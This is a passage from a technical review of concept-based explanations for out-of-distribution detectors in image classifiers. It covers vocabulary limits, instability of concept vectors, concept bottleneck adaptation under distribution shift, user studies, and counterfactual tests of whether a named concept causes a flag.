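The method mainly improves detection. The highest-scoring name is often a useful guess at what the picture shows, but it doesn't identify the properties that distinguish a doughnut from a bagel. An analyst could test how much the name matters by deleting it from the list and running the detector again. If the score for "bagel" rose, the name would be at least part of the reason for the flag.

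Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem. In another of the paper's experiments, which left out the proposed names, GPT-4o wrongly rejected a picture whose correct label was "centipede". Its stated reason was that the picture resembled a millipede and matched none of the 200 classes, although "centipede" was one of them and GPT-4o had given that class a confidence of 40.

### Novelty outside the vocabulary

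Detectors with a fixed set of concepts can describe an input only in terms of those concepts. The traffic-sign networks assign a colour, a shape and a class to every picture, whatever it shows. Kirchheim and colleagues give an example in which an OOD picture looks blue and round and the classifier labels it "keep left". These values satisfy the rules, so the detector accepts the picture, and the explanation gives no sign that it is unusual.

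Such coincidences are common. If the networks' answers were random, only 2.5% of OOD pictures would satisfy the rules, since 43 of the 1,720 combinations are valid. The AUROC of 0.861 implies that up to 28% did. The answers aren't independent, because all the networks are likely to give a round blue object the same answers as a round blue sign.

Kirchheim and colleagues added a network, trained with example OOD pictures, that recognises whether a picture shows a traffic sign. The AUROC rose from 99.85 to 99.94, although this network also mistook the blue object for a sign. When the network detects an OOD picture, the explanation is that the picture doesn't show a traffic sign, so the user learns little beyond the fact that it was flagged.

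A fixed vocabulary can also make a description misleading. When Wijaya and colleagues added random noise to the dSprites images, CBSD reported changes in all the concepts, especially size and rotation. The sizes and angles of the shapes hadn't changed, but the vocabulary didn't include a concept for noise. When they slanted the images, CBSD reported a change in rotation. A person who trusted these explanations might collect more images of rotated shapes when the problem was the camera.

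In *Reflexive Guidance*, the model generates names instead of using a fixed list, but it is limited to names that it has learned and can recognise in the picture. This works for common objects such as doughnuts but may fail for a rare disease on a tissue scan.

A detector could instead measure how poorly its concepts fit an input. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) does this for time series such as sensor readings, using the average distance between an input and the concept prototypes. In tests with changed operating conditions, a threshold that caught 95% of the OOD inputs also flagged 72% of the ID inputs on average. Even an accurate score would show only that a concept was missing, and a person would still have to find out which one.

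## How far the explanations can be trusted

### Novelty outside the concepts

Concepts learned from a network's activations can miss what is new in an input. Suppose a layer has two activations and the only concept vector is (1, 0). An ordinary input with activations (1, 0) and an unfamiliar one with activations (1, 5) both have a concept score of 1. Suppose also that the detector's score is minus the squared distance from the average in-distribution activations, which are also (1, 0). The ordinary input then scores 0 and the unfamiliar one scores −25. With a threshold of −9, the detector flags only the unfamiliar input, but a chart of concept scores shows identical bars for both.

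In real layers, the activations can change in many more ways without affecting the concept scores. If a layer has 512 activations per patch and the explanation uses 100 concept vectors, changes along at least 412 independent directions leave every score the same. A random change in the activations would have, on average, only about 20% of its squared length in the directions the concepts cover. The concepts probably miss less of what matters to the detector than this suggests, because the learning method searches for directions that matter to it.

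If the concepts miss a direction in activation space that the detector also ignores, the explanation loses nothing. Suppose a classifier computes 50 logits as weighted sums of the last layer's activations. MSP and Energy then depend on at most 50 directions, and 100 concept vectors could cover them all. In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, Mahalanobis had detection completeness on Places in the same range as the other four detectors, even though it can respond to every direction and so could lose more. The concepts apparently captured most of the information Mahalanobis needed to tell animals from scenes.

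Detection completeness would show a serious loss, but only on the OOD data used in the test. It was lower on Textures than on Places for all five detectors, and it could be even lower on blurred animals or medical scans.

For a single input, the gap between the original score and the rebuilt one shows the loss. In the two-activation example, a network g trained on ordinary inputs would turn the concept score of 1 into the activations (1, 0), so the rebuilt score would be 0 instead of −25. A developer could show this gap beside the concept bars. The user would then know that the explanation is incomplete, but not what it leaves out.

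### Concept scores on unfamiliar inputs

A concept's score can be misleading even if the concept covers the right direction, because the network computes the score from an input unlike its training data. For example, a blurred photograph of a collie still shows fur, but if blur lowers the score for "furry dog skin", the explanation will wrongly indicate that the fur is missing.

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, studied how concept bottleneck models fail when the inputs change. Their models use the activations φ(x) of a large pretrained network such as CLIP and compute the logits as

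f(x) = W C φ(x) + b

Each row of C is a concept vector of length one, and W and b turn the concept scores into logits. The researchers describe three possible failures:

- Noise or blur changes the concept scores, although the picture still contains the same concepts.
- Some concepts become more or less common, for instance when waterbirds appear on land, and W relies on concepts that no longer go with the class.
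- The concept set lacks something that the new inputs require, so no choice of W and b would work.

The experiments covered five pairs of datasets. The table gives the average accuracy per class, in percent, for two kinds of bottleneck. One uses named concepts learned from generated example pictures, and the other uses concepts found by the method of Yeh and colleagues. "Adapted" means that the bottleneck was adjusted to the new inputs with CONDA, the paper's method.

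| Data | Named: original | Named: changed | Named: adapted | Yeh: original | Yeh: changed | Yeh: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted pictures | 92.6 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 96.3 | 89.8 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted pictures | 66.0 | 51.5 | 53.9 | 83.9 | 72.3 | 70.8 |
| Waterbirds, changed backgrounds | 97.8 | 32.0 | 60.7 | 98.8 | 45.0 | 61.1 |
| Metashift, changed context | 97.9 | 84.5 | 93.7 | 97.2 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
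| Camelyon17, tissue from other hospitals | 89.1 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 |

Accuracy dropped most when the backgrounds changed. On Waterbirds it fell to 32%, which is worse than guessing between the two classes, and the model had presumably learned to classify the background. A linear classifier on the same activations, without concepts, fell from 97.4% to 54.1%. Passing the activations through concepts therefore made the problem worse, although people often expect them to make a model more robust.

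CONDA has three steps, one for each failure. It moves the concept vectors so that the concept scores of each class resemble those from training, then retrains W and b, and finally adds new concept vectors. The new inputs have no labels, so CONDA uses the more confident guess from two other classifiers built on the same pretrained network. One compares the picture with the class names, and the other is the linear classifier without concepts.

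Adaptation improved the named-concept bottleneck on all five datasets but made the Yeh bottleneck worse on three, probably because of the quality of the guessed labels. Choi and colleagues also tested a third bottleneck, with concepts proposed by GPT-3, giving 15 combinations of bottleneck and dataset. Adaptation raised accuracy in the 12 combinations where at least one of the two labelling classifiers was more accurate than the unadapted bottleneck, and lowered it in the other three.

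Adaptation has a more basic drawback for explaining a flag, because it assigns every new input to a known class. This suits a blurred collie, whose "furry dog skin" score should return to normal. But if the input is an unknown animal that CONDA labels "collie", adaptation moves its concept scores towards those of collies and removes the difference that the explanation should show. An analyst would have to know whether covariate or semantic shift caused the flag before using adaptation to explain it.

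Under semantic shift, there may be no consistent pattern of activations to describe. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, gave two ImageNet classifiers pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art with geometric and floral patterns, and pictures taken through microscopes. Neither is an ImageNet class. For each kind of content, they averaged the activations of 100 pictures at the layer before the classifier's output and scaled the average to sum to one. They scaled each picture's activations in the same way and measured how far its pattern P was from the average pattern Q:

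D(P‖Q) = Σₖ Pₖ log(Pₖ / Qₖ)

The result is zero if the patterns are identical. If half the pictures have the pattern (0.9, 0.1) and half have (0.1, 0.9), every picture has a divergence of 0.37 from the average.

In both networks, rangoli and microscopy pictures were substantially further from their own average than pictures of cats, dogs and cars were from theirs. The classifiers also assigned the rangoli and microscopy pictures to many unrelated ImageNet labels. The 2023 method of Choi and colleagues chooses the top concepts and the ID profile in its bar charts by predicted class, so two similar rangoli could get charts with different concepts and profiles. The user would then see no sign that the detector had flagged the same kind of picture twice.

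Ponde and colleagues caution that the networks may still extract useful features from these pictures. They measured raw activations, which can vary while the scores of a few well-chosen concepts stay stable. Microscopy pictures may also differ more from one another than cat pictures do. But in SAID's agreement test, GPT-5.5 judged feature labels to fit OOD pictures less often than ID pictures, which is another reason for caution.

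A concept score can misdescribe a picture and still correctly explain the detector's decision. For example, a shaggy carpet might get a high score for "furry dog skin", and the detector might accept the picture because of the same activations. Showing the user the patch with the highest score would let them notice the carpet.

### Different data, different concepts

Two analysts who explain the same detector with different pictures may find different concepts. Ramaswamy's hockey-arena example showed this for one class. Ramaswamy also named 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, using a different dataset each time, and 60 of them received very different names. One neuron was named "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

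The same study computed two TCAV vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each dataset. Each pair was almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. Yet the vectors detected their concepts well, with mean AUROCs of 92 and 88 for the two datasets.

Two concept vectors can give the same scores on in-distribution (ID) inputs but different scores on flagged ones. Suppose two activations are always equal on ID inputs. The concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give the same score as each other on every ID input, so no test on ID data can show which is better. But if a flagged input has the activations (3, 0), its concept score is 3 with the first vector and 0 with the second, so the concept would appear present in one explanation and absent in the other.

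Named concepts can also be harder to recognise than the class they are supposed to explain. Ramaswamy compared the two using normalised average precision, where higher is better. The median was 7.6% for a common set of concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes they are used to explain. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts such as body parts and colours and 65.9% for species. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to recognise than a bathroom. A network that can hardly recognise screen doors probably doesn't use them to recognise bathrooms.

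Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examined why a concept vector may not mean what its name suggests. They made artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, so they knew which properties defined each class. In one version of the data, triangles were the only red shapes, so the vector for "red" became entangled with "triangle". TCAV then indicated that red mattered for the class "striped triangles", although only the stripes and the shape defined it. The network probably wasn't relying on red, because it classified all 2,374 test pictures of striped triangles correctly.

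The choice of layer matters too. For the class "solid red squares", the vector for "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in another. Nicolson and colleagues repeated the comparison on an ImageNet classifier with 16 concepts and six classes. For 14% of the scores, at most three quarters of the layers agreed on whether the concept made the class more or less likely. They also proved that vectors in two different layers can have exactly the same effect only if the part of the network between those layers has a special form that is unlikely in practice. An explanation based on a single layer, like those in the 2023 paper by Choi and colleagues, may therefore change if the analyst picks a different layer.

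Their medical example shows how much the choice of negative examples matters. A network classified skin lesions as melanoma or not, and the concepts were features that doctors look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The linear classifiers that produce the concept vectors were only 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random pictures, and 60–75% accurate when they were pictures that lacked the feature. But with the second set of negative examples, the vectors for regular and irregular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11, while the vector for regular vessels had a zero or negative similarity with every other concept. The two opposite concepts were each other's closest match, perhaps because they shared the same negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful results.

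The auxiliary OOD data may have a similar influence on a detector's concepts, because the separability term rewards a contrast with whatever the detector flags. Choi and colleagues obtained similar completeness with altered training pictures, but they leave open how the choice affects the explanations. Nicolson and colleagues also showed that a vector can come to represent "stripes on the left" if the example pictures have stripes only there. This is less of a concern here because the detector method applies each vector to every patch separately, so the vector can't favour one side of the picture in this direct way.

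More data can make a concept vector more stable without making it more accurate. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that adding concept examples generally steadies the vector's direction and the measured sensitivity to the concept. The paper distinguishes this stability from the quality of the concept, since a large set of examples can still represent the concept poorly. For example, if every picture of a "CEO" shows someone in a suit, adding a thousand more such pictures will make the vector very stable, but it will represent suits rather than CEOs.

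Analysts can at least measure how much an explanation depends on these choices. They could learn the concepts several times, with different random starting points and auxiliary data, and keep only those that reappear. To judge whether a concept has reappeared, they should compare concept scores on both ID and flagged inputs. Cosine similarity alone would reject the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the earlier example as a match, even for ID inputs, where their scores agree perfectly. Comparing scores only on ID inputs would miss their disagreement on the flagged input.

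### Whether the explanations help people

Even a stable and faithful explanation is of little use if people can't act on it. Choi and colleagues call a user study the ultimate way to evaluate explanations, but they didn't run one, partly because users have no clear hypothesis about what makes an input unfamiliar. A brief search found no user study of OOD flags that come with explanations, though some may exist. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) covers a related topic, decisions that people make together with AI.

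The closest evidence on concepts comes from explanations of classifications. Ramaswamy recruited 125 people online, most of them with little knowledge of machine learning, and showed each person ten pictures of scenes. Three groups each saw a list of concepts, with 8, 16 or 32 entries depending on the group, and marked which ones were present. A scoring rule used their marks to predict which of four classes the model had chosen. A fourth group instead saw ten example pictures for each class and guessed the model's answer directly.

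| Explanation | Present concepts that people recognised | Model's answer predicted correctly | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Concepts had little or no advantage over example pictures. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 23.9 points for eight concepts and 30.2 for example pictures. If these measure differences between participants and each group had about 31 people, the 4.8-point gap has a standard error of about 7 and could easily be due to chance.

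When asked to weigh simplicity against accuracy, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy recommends staying below 32. The bar charts for detectors usually show five concepts, well within this limit, but the full set of 100 concepts and SAID's lists of active features can far exceed it. Developers looking for a fault may accept longer explanations than the participants did.

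People in the study had to mark the concepts themselves, while a detector's chart already gives the user the concept scores. But to judge a flag, the user still has to check whether those scores fit the picture. Participants missed more than a quarter of the concepts present, even when they had only eight to look for. Someone who overlooks the fur in a picture will wrongly conclude that a high fur score is a mistake.

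A study could ask people to tell correct flags from errors, since this decides whether they should override the detector. One group would see only the detector's score, a second would see example pictures, and a third would see the concept chart. A fourth group should see a chart from a different picture. If the fourth group did as well as the third, the concepts would not be the reason for any improvement. Researchers would also need to measure how often people override a correct flag, because a persuasive explanation could make them too confident.

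### Changing a concept to see whether the flag changes

An explanation that names a concept implies that the input would be less unusual if the concept were different. An analyst can test this by changing the concept, keeping everything else as constant as possible, and running the original detector again. Completeness and Shapley values can't replace this test because they concern performance over many pictures.

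One way to test an explanation is to replace the activations a with a + tv, where v is the concept vector and t is the step size, and check whether the detector's score crosses the threshold. For the flagged input (1, 5) at the start of this section, a step along the concept vector (1, 0) changes the score from −25 to −25 − t², so no step in either direction makes the detector accept the input. A step of 2 down the second axis leads to (1, 3) and a score of −9, which just meets the threshold. The cause of the flag therefore lies outside the concept.

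Related concepts complicate the test, because a step along one vector also changes the scores of the others. If the vectors for "fur" and "dog face" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the analyst can take the step (1, −0.75), which raises the fur score by 1 and leaves the face score unchanged. Large steps can produce activations that no real picture would have, and a distance-based detector may react to that, so Nicolson and colleagues scale their steps down. The analyst can also try random steps of the same length. If these change the flag as often as the fur step does, the test gives no evidence that fur matters.

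The other way is to change the picture. Ramaswamy suggests using generative models to make pictures with and without a concept and observing how the classifier's predictions change. The same idea works for a detector. An analyst might recolor the wrongly flagged horse brown, or remove a watermark. Editing can leave traces that affect the detector's score, so the analyst should also make an irrelevant edit of similar size and confirm that it barely changes the score.

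The two tests answer different questions, and comparing them helps to locate a fault in the explanation.

| After changing the picture | After changing the activations | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| flag changes | flag changes | the detector relies on the named concept |
| flag changes | flag stays | the vector misses part of the concept, or the edit changed something else |
| flag stays | flag changes | the detector relies on this direction, but the name is wrong |
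| flag stays | flag stays | the concept is not the reason, or not the only one |

A blurred picture of an unknown animal may stay flagged after sharpening because the animal alone is unusual enough to be flagged. The analyst should therefore record the score as well as the decision. If sharpening raises the score from 1.0 to 2.5, still below the threshold of 3, the picture stays flagged even though blur was part of the reason for the flag.

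Checking whether a method's explanations are generally right takes more than one picture. An analyst could take 100 flagged pictures, restore in each the concept that the explanation gives as the cause of the flag, and count how many the detector then accepts. The analyst would then repeat the test with a concept that isn't given as a cause, using steps of the same size. Counts of 60 and 10 would be good evidence that the explanations identify causes, but if the counts were 60 and 55, restoring almost any concept would have worked about as well.
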